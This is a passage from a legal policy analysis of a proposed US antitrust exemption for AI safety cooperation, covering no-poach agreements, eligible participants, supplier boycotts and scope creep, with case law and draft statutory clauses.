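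- Developers could agree to charge at least $50,000 for access to any model that is skilled at hacking, so that casual criminals cannot afford it. A high price does limit use.
- In a staged release, one developer could supply only banks and the other only hospitals, on the ground that each can vet one kind of customer thoroughly. Every bank would then have a single supplier.
- Developers could agree to cap the number of researchers who work on more capable models. This would slow development in much the same way as a compute limit.

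In each case the companies would have to prove that safety was their only purpose, and a judge might not believe them. They would have a good textual argument, though, because the sponsors excluded price-fixing and market division from the first clause but not the second. A court could conclude that the second clause allows both practices when they serve to limit a dangerous model.

Extending the existing list to the second clause would cause a different problem. Developers that agree to release a model only to vetted customers are refusing to supply everybody else, so the word "boycotting" might cancel the protection that the clause is meant to give. Boycotts therefore need separate wording. For the other items, a drafter could write:

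> (a) Neither paragraph of section 3(a) protects an agreement or exchange by which competitors:
>
> (1) set a price, a minimum price, a discount or any other charge;
>
> (2) divide customers, territories or products among themselves; or
>
> (3) share price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.
>
> (b) Subsection (a)(3) does not apply to:
>
> (1) the cost of a safeguard or of the parties' joint safety work;
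>
> (2) details of an account that the sender has investigated and reasonably suspects of creating a covered artificial intelligence security risk; or
>
> (3) the part of a plan that the recipient needs in order to understand such a risk, or to carry out a delay of which the parties have notified the Assistant Attorney General.

Under this wording, the minimum price and the division of banks and hospitals would lose protection whatever the companies' motives. The cap on researchers would stay protected because it concerns hiring.

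### Lending staff to a rival

Hiring matters to a safety exemption because the bill defines "assistance" to include personnel. Northway and Eastgate are the two invented developers whose models can break into hospital networks. Suppose Northway has eight engineers who know how to contain such a model and Eastgate has none. Northway could lend the eight to Eastgate for four months, which would help hospitals more than a written report would. But Northway would worry about losing its best people to permanent jobs at Eastgate, so it would probably ask Eastgate to promise not to hire them.

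That promise is a no-poach agreement, an agreement between employers not to recruit or hire each other's staff. The bill clearly protects the loan, but it is unclear whether it protects the promise. Northway could argue that the promise is one of the terms on which it provides "assistance". An engineer who wanted to move to Eastgate could reply that refusing to hire someone is not a form of assistance.

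The existing list gives the engineer some help, because a court might treat a no-poach agreement as "allocating a market between competitors", with the employers dividing workers instead of customers. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) note that people sometimes call these promises "market allocation" agreements. Northway would answer that a promise covering eight people does not divide a market. In 2023 a federal judge in Connecticut accepted a similar argument and acquitted six aerospace managers accused of restricting the hiring of engineers. The judge found that the restrictions had so many exceptions that engineers could still change jobs.

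Pay information is probably safer under the bill, because wages are a cost to the employer and the list excludes exchanges of cost information. A staff loan could still reveal pay by accident. If Northway bills Eastgate for each engineer's salary, Eastgate learns how much or how little it would have to offer to hire them. According to the 2025 guidelines, companies in a legitimate joint venture can break the law by sharing pay data, and passing the data through a third party does not necessarily make the exchange legal. Northway could avoid this by charging the same daily fee for every engineer, set without reference to any individual's salary.

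### When a no-poach promise is ancillary

Employers can compete for workers even when they sell different things. The 2025 guidelines give the example of aircraft makers and their parts suppliers, which may hire from the same pool of engineers. AI developers compete for both customers and researchers. Under the guidelines, a promise not to "cold call" a rival's staff counts as a restriction on hiring, even if the staff can still apply for jobs. The Justice Department may prosecute such promises as crimes.

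In a footnote, the agencies accept that a no-poach term may need a fuller analysis of its effects if it is ancillary to a broader collaboration. A standalone no-poach term is illegal even if nobody's pay fell.

The best-known case of hiring promises made outside any wider collaboration comes from Silicon Valley. In its complaint in *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), the U.S. Department of Justice accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of making five agreements between 2005 and 2007 not to cold call technical staff. Apple kept a "Do Not Call List", and Google put similar instructions in its hiring manual. Apple complained to Google twice about its recruiters, and each time Google investigated and reported back. According to the government, Adobe accepted Apple's proposal because it expected retaliation if it refused. The companies did not tell their employees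 about the agreements.

Several of the companies were also working together on real projects. The government argued that the agreements were not ancillary to this work because they had no limit by place, job, product or time. It added that the same companies had run other joint projects with no such agreement, or with a much narrower one. A court would look for this kind of evidence in an AI case. If Northway has lent engineers to another company without a no-hire term, it will struggle to explain why it needs one with Eastgate.

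The six companies settled on the day the government sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2011 decree in *United States of America v. Adobe Systems, Inc. et al* barred them from agreeing with anyone to refrain from competing for employees, but allowed promises not to solicit staff where these were reasonably necessary for specified purposes. For a joint project, the companies had to identify the project, limit the promise to employees they expected to work on it directly, identify those employees, set an end date or event, and sign the terms. A drafter can base most of a safe harbour on those conditions.

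The workers received nothing from the settlement with the government and had to sue for themselves. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a case on behalf of about 64,000 employees, or roughly $6,500 each before lawyers' fees. The employees' expert had estimated their total loss at about $3 billion. If an exemption had covered the agreements, the employees would have recovered nothing.

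*Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021) gives an example of an ancillary promise. Both companies supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. When AMN had more requests than it could fill, it passed some to Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. Aya later began recruiting them, AMN ended the arrangement, and Aya sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for AMN. The judges found that the promise was reasonably necessary because it let AMN give work to a competitor without losing staff to it. They therefore applied the rule of reason, and Aya could not show a substantial harm to competition. They also held that courts should consider whether a narrower promise would have worked when applying the rule of reason, not when deciding whether a promise is ancillary.

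A later decision, *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), was less generous to employers. McDonald's used to forbid its restaurants to hire anyone who had worked at another McDonald's in the previous six months. The federal appeals court in Chicago revived a lawsuit by workers over this rule. The judges wanted evidence about why such a broad rule was necessary, and they refused to let benefits to customers excuse lower pay for workers. Their reasoning would make it harder for an AI developer to defend a hiring restriction on the ground that it protects the public.

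Prosecutors have had mixed results. They lost the aerospace case and a 2022 trial against the dialysis company DaVita over its hiring agreements. But in April 2025, a jury in Las Vegas convicted Eduardo Lopez, a home nursing executive, of conspiring to hold down nurses' pay. An employer that signs a no-poach agreement therefore probably faces more danger from its workers' lawsuits than from a criminal trial.

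Northway and Eastgate could write their promise in several ways, and a court would probably treat them differently:

- Eastgate promises not to hire the eight engineers during the four-month loan and for 90 days afterwards. This resembles the promise in *Aya*, so a court would probably find it ancillary and apply the rule of reason.
- Eastgate promises not to hire any Northway employee for two years. Most of Northway's employees have nothing to do with the loan, so the promise is much broader than necessary, and a court could apply the per se rule.
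- The companies lend nobody, and promise not to hire each other's safety researchers. There is no project that the promise could serve, and the per se rule would very likely apply.

Agency policy is too unstable to settle the matter. The 2016 version of the agencies' guidance already allowed terms "reasonably necessary to a larger legitimate collaboration", according to a panel summary by the consultancy Analysis Group, but one panellist thought the agencies had since grown more sceptical of such justifications. The 2016 version passed unanimously, whereas the FTC approved the 2025 guidelines by three votes to two (Kozol, 2025, *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*), and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against them.

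### Whether keeping safety staff is a safety measure

Developers could argue that a no-poach agreement would make AI safer. Few people know how to contain a dangerous model. If a rival hires one of them during an urgent repair, the repair takes longer, and a richer company could recruit a smaller one's whole safety team. A departing researcher also takes with her knowledge of flaws her old employer hasn't fixed yet.

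The argument for a no-poach agreement is strongest for a named engineer on an unfinished repair. It is much weaker for safety staff in general, because an employer that wants to keep them can raise their pay, listen to their concerns, or make sure at least two people understand every safeguard. These measures cost the employer money, whereas a no-poach agreement passes the cost to the staff. The agreement also would not keep anybody at work, since an unhappy Northway engineer could still leave for a university, a government office or a developer outside the agreement.

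A training pause is a weaker reason to allow no-hire agreements than it seems. Researchers with no model to train may want to leave, and the companies in the pause would fear losing them. But the other members are not training anything either, so the likeliest recruiters are companies that refused to pause, and a no-hire agreement among the members would not bind them.

Researchers could lose a lot of pay. The economist Matthew Gibson estimated that the Silicon Valley agreements cut salaries at the companies involved by roughly 5%. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 AI researchers earning $1 million each, the same cut would save their employers $50 million a year. A court applying the bill's purpose test would have to ask whether a saving of that size was incidental. Lower pay could also hurt safety by giving talented people less reason to specialise in it.

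A no-poach agreement would also make it harder for researchers to resign in protest. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that safety had lost out to new products. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic. If the two companies had agreed not to hire each other's safety staff, he would have had to choose between staying quiet and giving up work at one of the few companies that build the most advanced models. A no-poach agreement among all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would keep each member's researchers from moving to any of the other five.

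Employees can also pressure a company by threatening to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The threat was credible only because Microsoft was free to hire them. The employees used their power to support the chief executive against the people who were supposed to oversee him, so job mobility should not be treated as a safety measure in itself. But the episode shows how much influence over a company's decisions researchers would lose if its rivals could not hire them.

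Secrecy would make the loss worse. The bill requires no notice for staff loans and keeps notices about joint delays confidential, so researchers might never learn that their employer had restricted where they could work next. The 2015 Act expressly preserves federal and state whistleblower protections, but the 2026 bill omits that clause. A separate law protects employees who report antitrust crimes, including no-poach agreements, from retaliation. If an exemption made the agreement legal, an employee who reported it would have a weaker claim to that protection, and might have to show that she reasonably believed it was a crime.

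On this evidence, the safety argument supports a short-term promise not to hire the people on a particular project, but not an agreement covering all safety staff, which would mainly lower their pay and leave them less free to object.

### Two ways to write the hiring clause

A drafter who wants to encourage staff loans could protect a narrow no-hire term:

> (a) A developer that lends employees to a competitor for a covered artificial intelligence security purpose may obtain the competitor's promise not to hire them, if the written agreement:
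>
> (1) describes one project and names each employee the promise covers;
>
> (2) covers only employees who work on that project for the competitor;
>
> (3) ends the promise no later than 90 days after the employee's work on the project ends, and within one year of the start of the loan; and
>
> (4) requires the lender to give each employee a copy before the loan starts, and to let the employee refuse the loan without penalty.
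>
> (b) The promise does not bind the competitor after the lender dismisses the employee, or after the employee reports a suspected danger or breach of law to the lender, a public authority or Congress.
>
> (c) This section does not protect any other agreement about recruiting, hiring or pay.

Subsection (b) would have left someone in Leike's position free to move. An employee could make a weak report just to escape the promise, but the lender would lose at most a few months of protection. Paragraph (4) addresses the secrecy of the Silicon Valley agreements. It requires notice instead of consent because California voids most contracts that stop employees from working for a competitor, so the engineer's signature might turn an agreement between two companies into an illegal contract with a worker.

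The alternative is to exclude hiring altogether:

> Nothing in this Act protects an agreement between employers about recruiting, hiring, pay or benefits, or an exchange between them of information about workers' pay, even if it is part of an activity that this Act otherwise protects.

The full exclusion would leave Northway's promise about the eight engineers to ordinary antitrust law rather than forbid it, and a court would probably find the promise ancillary, as in *Aya*. But Northway would lose certainty, because an engineer could sue and the companies would have to defend the promise under the rule of reason. The full exclusion would also remove the cap on researchers from the clause on joint limits. The narrow term does that only if Congress includes subsection (c).

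The full exclusion is the better starting point. No developer has publicly said that it refused to lend safety staff because it could not stop a rival from hiring them, and the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 did not require staff loans. Companies can also avoid the problem by using an independent evaluator instead of lending staff. If developers later show that this problem is preventing staff loans, Congress could add the narrow term.

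Neither clause would make a no-hire promise enforceable in every state. The exemption covers antitrust laws, and California's rule on employment contracts is a separate statute. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a client's promise not to hire a consulting firm's employees, because it covered people who had never worked on the client's project. The court did not decide whether a narrower promise would be enforceable. A developer in San Francisco would therefore be wise to name the engineers it lends in the promise, even if Congress did not require it to.

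## Which companies may take part

The harm an agreement can do depends partly on who signs it. Two developers that agree on a compute limit restrict only themselves, but if a chipmaker joins, the three can restrict everyone who needs chips. A drafter therefore has to decide which businesses the exemption protects and what each may do under it.

### What "non-Federal entity" means

The U.S. Senate text protects agreements between "2 or more non-Federal entities", a term from the 2015 Act. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) covers "any private entity" and state, tribal and local governments. A private entity is any person, company, partnership, cooperative or nonprofit, including its officers, employees and agents. The definition excludes federal bodies, which don't need an exemption because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government.

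OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, METR, a hospital and a two-person start-up would all qualify. No participant has to build AI, so two banks could use the exemption without a developer taking part. The sponsors based the exemption on the 2015 Act, whose antitrust clause protects only private entities, but extended it to public bodies. The change mainly helps institutions such as state universities, whose laboratories could test AI models alongside companies.

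The definition excludes any "foreign power", which includes foreign governments and organisations that a foreign government directs and controls. Cohere, a Canadian developer, therefore qualifies, as would a private Chinese developer that its government does not direct and control. An American laboratory that warned Moonshot AI about a dangerous flaw could claim the exemption, even though Moonshot's alleged distillation of an American model is the kind of conduct the sponsors want companies to fight. Exempting such exchanges makes sense for urgent warnings, since a model that escapes control in Beijing is dangerous elsewhere. It makes much less sense for "assistance", which includes hardware and staff, although export controls would still apply.

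### What each group can add, and what it can harm

| Group | What it can add to safety | Main risk of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Early knowledge of new dangers, and control over the most capable models | They can stop competing with each other |
| Small developers | Reports of attacks that the large companies do not see | A distiller could join to learn how others detect it |
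| Chipmakers | Records of who bought advanced chips | They can cut off a customer's rival |
| Cloud providers | Measurements of the computing power a customer rents | They can cut off a developer that competes with their own models |
| Evaluators | Tests that no competitor has to run | They can carry secrets between rivals |
| Deployers | Records of what goes wrong in real use | Developers can steer their purchases |

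Cloud providers are best placed to check a compute limit. Suppose several developers agree that no training run will exceed 10^26 operations, and one of them rents 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The chips would need about 145 days to reach the limit. The provider's billing records show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. If the rental lasted 60 days, the developer could not have broken the limit with those chips. The provider could not tell from the records alone whether a 200-day rental had broken it, because the developer might have trained one large model, trained several small ones or answered customers' questions. The provider also cannot see what the developer rents elsewhere.

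Chipmakers usually know less about who is using their chips, because they may lose track of a chip once they sell it. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, a list of Nvidia's customers would not have shown who was using the chips.

Deployers are businesses that use AI in their own products or operations, such as banks and electricity companies. They often hold the best evidence of what goes wrong, because when a bank runs a model on its own servers, the developer may see none of the model's mistakes. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, notes in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that his company's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can affect far more people than the user.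 The 2026 bill's category on human control already mentions deployers, operators, users and auditors alongside developers.

Chris Lehane of OpenAI cited airlines as a precedent for rivals working together on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Airlines are deployers of aircraft that other companies build, and in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team they study accident data with manufacturers, pilots' unions and regulators. The talks Lehane described involve only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so his example supports a wider group than the one now meeting.

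Including deployers is difficult because they are also customers. A meeting about incidents can easily become a discussion of which models are "safe" to buy, and developers of closed models could use it to turn deployers such as banks against open ones. Some deployers also get privileged access to models. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme whose members had exclusive access to the Mythos preview, and mentions a ProMarket analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. A violation seems doubtful if Anthropic chose its partners on its own, since a company may usually decide whom to supply.

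Deployers can also restrict one another. The bill's clause on joint limits covers the "use" of AI, so five banks could agree not to let AI approve loans, citing a danger to the payment system. Borrowers might lose a faster and cheaper service, even though no AI developer was part of the agreement.

### Suppliers that coordinate their customers

A vertical agreement is one between companies at different stages of production, such as a supplier and its customer. Courts judge nearly all of these under the rule of reason. A cloud provider that decides on its own to require every customer to report large training runs probably needs no exemption.

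A supplier can also use vertical agreements to bring competitors together, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, its contracts are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that its rivals would do the same.

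A chipmaker that writes the same limit on training compute into every contract has not necessarily created an agreement among the developers, because each may have dealt only with the chipmaker. But no developer wants to be the only one with a limit. If the chipmaker gets each developer to sign by promising that the others will too, a court could find that the developers agreed with one another. A compute limit imposed by a supplier would therefore probably need an exemption as much as one the developers negotiated themselves.

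A group boycott is an agreement between companies not to deal with a particular competitor, supplier or customer. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores*, a small appliance shop sued the department store chain next door. According to *Antitrust Laws*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, the shop claimed that the chain had used its buying power to make ten appliance manufacturers refuse to supply it, or supply it only on very poor terms. The defendants replied that shoppers had lost nothing because hundreds of other dealers nearby were doing well. The U.S. Supreme Court (1959) held that this was no defence.

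### The gas burner without a seal of approval

The closest parallel to withholding chips from a developer is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and rival burner makers, tested burners and put a "seal of approval" on those that passed.

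Radiant submitted its burner twice and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members: two utilities, two pipeline companies and six burner makers. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, which would leave those burners with no buyers.

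Two lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court reasoned that Radiant had not shown any harm to the public, such as a fall in total burner sales. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a conspiracy to refuse gas was harmful by its nature, even if the victim was so small that its destruction "makes little difference to the economy". The justices decided only that the case could proceed, not whether the tests were biased or the utilities had conspired.

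Suppose the leading AI developers agree on a compute limit and a small developer, Southfield, refuses to join. A chipmaker then agrees with the signatories to sell advanced chips only to companies that have signed. Southfield may have a better model, but it cannot train the next one without those chips, much as Radiant's customers could not use its burners without gas. The signatories would gain if Southfield failed, as rival burner makers would have gained if Radiant had.

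The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a shop. The per se rule generally applies only to groups that have market power or exclusive access to something their competitors need. A few companies that control most of the supply of advanced chips would probably meet that condition.

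Southfield might still lose under the 2026 bill. Since the bill's ban on boycotts does not cover joint limits, the chipmaker and the developers could argue that refusing to sell chips is a way of "limiting" the training of AI. If they proved that safety was their exclusive purpose, Southfield would have no antitrust claim.

Supporters of a cut-off can reply that a limit that binds only its signatories may achieve little, because a careless Southfield could still buy chips and undo everyone else's restraint. This objection is serious, but it supports giving the decision to a public authority, which could hear Southfield's side and would not profit from its absence. An exemption can still let a supplier enforce a limit against a developer that accepted it, since that developer, unlike Southfield, agreed to the rule and can leave the agreement.

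### Owners, suppliers and competitors at once

Cloud providers are less convincing as referees because they have a financial interest in the result. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, with rights to its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI.

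These companies also compete with the developers they invest in. Amazon sells computing power to AI companies, offers their models to its cloud customers and develops its own Nova models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to one million AI chips. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

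In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, so Google and its DeepMind unit count as one company. A minority stake does not have this effect, so Microsoft and OpenAI almost certainly count as two. An agreement between them to delay a model would fall under the Sherman Act and could need the exemption.

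But a stake can make competition less intense. Suppose a customer who brings Microsoft $100 of profit a year switches to OpenAI, which earns the same profit from them. Microsoft loses $100, but its 27% share of OpenAI's gain is worth up to $27. Microsoft therefore has less reason to compete for the customer than a company with no stake, and it loses less from a delay that favours OpenAI.

The first lawsuit over a slowdown also involves companies with such ties. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats the four companies as competitors, although Google is also a shareholder in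 Anthropic and one of its main suppliers.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that these partnerships most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply money and computing infrastructure while developers build models. He may be right, and start-ups could hardly have paid for their chips without such investors. But even an efficient partnership can give a cloud provider reasons not to report breaches. A provider that reports a breach by a company it partly owns lowers the value of its investment. It also earns more when its customers use more computing power, so it has a reason to overlook breaches by any of them.

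Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a much more drastic remedy, under which companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not hold stakes in each other. Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company". An antitrust exemption can address ties between companies without restructuring the industry. It can require companies to disclose their ties in the notice to the Justice Department, and have suppliers give their usage records to an evaluator with no stake in any of the developers. The evaluator would then decide whether anyone had broken the limit.

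### What smaller developers object to

Gomez calls the proposed waiver a request for permission to form a cartel, and compares it with the Securities and Exchange Commission's treatment of credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the commission gave three agencies a special status without publishing criteria that others could meet. The agencies also took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Gomez writes that still only three agencies had that status 25 years later, and that they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

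Four more rating agencies later gained the status, but mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress removed one barrier to entry by replacing the informal process with public registration under published rules. About ten agencies are now registered, but the original three still issue more than nine in ten ratings.

Gomez also cites Europe's 1985 exemption for car manufacturers, who argued that they should control who sold and serviced their cars because modern vehicles were so complex. The European Commission loosened those rules in 2002, partly to help independent repairers compete. AI developers could make a similar claim about who is competent to handle a powerful model.

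Cohere has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells AI to customers who do not want to depend on American laboratories, and together with the German developer Aleph Alpha it is worth about $20 billion. Nolan (2026) writes in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Cohere's CEO, Gomez, has spent years planning for foreign governments to cut off access to the best models. His commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who has no such interest, also sees the companies as seeking protection from challengers. Inviting Cohere to join would not fully satisfy Gomez. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that in Toronto on 15 September he accepted that the risks are real but said that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation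 with industry.

Supporters of the bill say that it also helps small companies. A Law Reform Institute article in Just Security points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members and does not include SpaceXAI. Supporters are correct that, as a matter of law, the bill would protect any developer, including those with few existing ways to collaborate.

But the bill lets a start-up collaborate only with companies that are willing. The Forum's six members could exchange warnings under the exemption and refuse to include anyone else. A refused company could claim that this was a boycott, which the information clause does not protect. After *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, though, it would probably have to prove that it could not compete without the information. Start-ups could form their own group, but they would lack the large companies' information about attacks.

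Excluding smaller companies also harms safety, since attackers who fail against one company's model can try a less protected one. Some admission rules are justified, though, because a hostile laboratory could register a small company and apply to join. A group could reasonably check who owns an applicant and whether it can keep vulnerability reports secure. It should not require a minimum revenue, a large fee or a promise to join a compute limit, because none of these helps protect the reports.

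### Three ways to write the membership rule

| Rule | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any entity, as in the 2026 bill | Nobody has to ask whether a hospital or start-up qualifies | A chipmaker has the same freedom to restrict AI as the company that develops it |
| Listed roles with listed activities | Each group may do only what it is needed for | Some companies have several roles, and new kinds of business may fit none |
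| Developers above a size threshold, with open admission | Few members, and easy for officials to supervise | Small developers, deployers and suppliers have no protection |

Congress could borrow a size threshold from the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Open admission would let any developer join on equal terms once it reached that size. The threshold makes sense in the FRONTIER Act because it spares small companies a burden, but in an exemption it would deny them a benefit. It would also miss small models that distillation has made dangerous.

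A market-share limit would exclude the leading developers, whose restraint matters most. According to aicentral, ICLE, a law and economics research centre, recommended that the antitrust agencies use a 25% threshold for joint research. A group of start-ups would easily stay below that threshold, but an agreement among the leading developers would not.

Listed roles are the best choice, provided that warnings remain open to everyone. The vertical and horizontal parts of an agreement would then have different rules. A drafter could write:

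> Any non-Federal entity may provide or exchange information under section 3(a)(1). A group that does so regularly must admit any applicant that meets published security requirements and give reasons for any refusal. Only developers may make an agreement under section 3(a)(2), and each may delay or limit only artificial intelligence that it develops. A chipmaker or cloud provider may give an independent evaluator records of a party's computing power, with that party's consent, but may not receive the evaluator's findings about another company. An evaluator is independent only if it owns no part of any developer and no developer owns any part of it. This Act does not protect an agreement to deny any person chips, computing capacity, models or customers, or to offer that person worse terms, because that person has not joined an agreement.

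*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint published at Vanderbilt University, would bar providers of general-purpose models from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed or quality, including in favour of their own services. Subsection (d) applies a similar principle, but only to companies that use the exemption. A cloud provider could still refuse a customer for its own reasons, such as unpaid bills or evidence of crime.

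Under subsection (b), ordinary antitrust law would still apply to the five banks' agreement about loans, unless the banks were restricting a model they had built themselves. Subsection (c) would let Amazon report on Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centres without learning what Google had reported. It would not let Amazon join an agreement to stop supplying an outsider, and Amazon's Nova team would have to follow the rules for developers.

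The consent requirement in subsection (c) could let a developer cheat by renting chips from a provider it had not named. The agreement could require each party to list all its suppliers and let the evaluator compare the suppliers' records with that party's electricity bills. A developer that trained a model in a data centre nobody knew about would still escape detection, and only a government with powers to inspect data centres could do much about that.

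## How an exemption's coverage widens after enactment

Some years after an exemption takes effect, it may protect agreements that nobody mentioned when Congress voted for it. Critics call this scope creep, and it can happen in four ways:

- Judges or officials read a vague word generously.
- Companies that meet to discuss safety drift into discussing business.
- Congress amends the law to cover more activities.
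- A body set up for one purpose outlives it and takes on others.

An exemption's coverage can widen without Congress amending the law. These changes are harder to notice and reverse than amendments because they don't require a public vote.

### Vague words and the rule of narrow reading

A union is an agreement among workers about the price of their labour, so Congress exempted unions from the antitrust laws in 1914 and 1932. Independent contractors usually count as separate businesses, which may not agree on their fees. But in 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston applied the exemption to jockeys in Puerto Rico who were independent contractors and had refused to race in a pay dispute. In January 2025 the FTC took a similar view in a policy statement.

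Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats the FTC's statement as a caution for AI. An agency can explain how it reads an existing exemption but cannot create a new one, and attempts to widen an exemption lead to disputes about the agency's authority and the effects on outsiders. The jockeys' victory extended an old exemption to more people without a vote in Congress, though many people would call the result fair because the jockeys had little in common with a cartel.

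The main protection against this widening is that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The leading case concerns a 1945 law that exempts "the business of insurance" where states regulate it. Blue Shield of Texas sold policies that covered prescription drugs, and it offered pharmacies a contract. At pharmacies that signed, policyholders paid $2 per prescription, and Blue Shield paid the pharmacy only what the pharmacy had paid for the drug. Policyholders who went elsewhere paid the full price and got back 75% of the amount above $2, so a $10 prescription cost them $4. Independent pharmacies in San Antonio sued, claiming that the contracts fixed prices and steered customers away from them.

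In *Group Life and Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the exemption did not cover the contracts. The majority reasoned that Congress had exempted the business of insurance, not everything that insurance companies do. Insurance means spreading a risk among many policyholders, and the contracts only reduced what Blue Shield paid for drugs. The Court added that courts must construe even express antitrust exemptions narrowly. It did not decide whether the contracts were illegal, and in 1984 an appeals court upheld a judgment for Blue Shield.

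AI developers might jointly bargain for cheaper chips, promise to spend the savings on safety research, and argue that their agreement "relates to" a covered risk. A judge who followed *Royal Drug* would probably reject that argument because the developers, like Blue Shield, were just buying supplies.

But a judge can apply the rule of narrow reading only where the wording is ambiguous. The 2026 bill protects agreements "otherwise limiting" the development of AI, and a permanent ceiling on computing power easily fits that phrase. Four justices also read the insurance exemption more broadly than the majority did, so a company cannot be sure how narrowly a court will read the next one. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), the Supreme Court gave exemptions from the federal overtime law a "fair reading" rather than a narrow one. AI developers could argue that antitrust exemptions should be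 read the same way.

The rule also has no effect until somebody sues. The bill keeps notices of joint delays confidential and requires no notice of information exchanges, so customers may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

### Meetings that drift from safety to business

In *İnsanlık namına yavaşlıyormuş gibi yapmak* (roughly, "Pretending to slow down for humanity's sake"), Turkish competition-law adviser Recep Gündüz writes that executives of rival companies in many countries hesitate even to share a restaurant table, because the conversation can easily turn to output, capacity or the pace of innovation.

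The European diesel cartel shows how an exemption's coverage can widen. The carmakers held regular technical meetings, and their lawful work on a standard AdBlue filler neck concerned the same equipment as their illegal agreement on tank sizes.

Northway and Eastgate, the two invented developers, could drift beyond safety work in much the same way. Suppose their engineers hold a weekly call about the flaw that lets their models break into hospital networks. In the first week they exchange technical details. By the fourth they are comparing how long the repairs will take. In the eighth, Eastgate mentions that its repair will arrive with its next model in May. A Northway product manager then joins the calls because the repair affects her launch, and by the twelfth week both companies are planning to launch in May.

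Each call followed reasonably from the last, and every topic related to hospital security. But the companies may have agreed on a launch date without notifying the Justice Department.

### What Congress added to the research statute

The research statute, which today protects joint testing, began as the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. It covered joint research but not joint manufacturing. Congress extended it to production in 1993, and in 2004 gave similar protection to bodies that write voluntary standards. An opponent of any new exemption could cite these extensions as a warning that its coverage might also widen.

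The details suggest that Congress made considered choices. It extended the Act to production after several years of debate but left out joint marketing. For production ventures, it limited the relief from triple damages to those that had their main facilities in the United States and whose owners, if foreign, came from countries that gave American companies equal antitrust treatment. These conditions served industrial policy more than competition, but lawmakers had clearly thought about who would benefit.

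The 2004 amendment was even narrower, because it protected the standards bodies but left the companies on their committees exposed to triple damages. In the same law, Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for antitrust crimes from three years to ten, and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million. Neither amendment made the statute a full exemption, because the rule of reason still applies.

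Congress can also widen an exemption by copying it into a new law with broader terms. The sponsors of the 2026 bill took the antitrust clause of the 2015 Act, added protection for agreements to hold back products, and shortened the list of conduct that stays illegal. These changes were also public, but they went much further than either change to the research statute. Supporters are right that the bill follows the 2015 precedent on sharing information, but their claim is much less convincing for agreements to hold back products.

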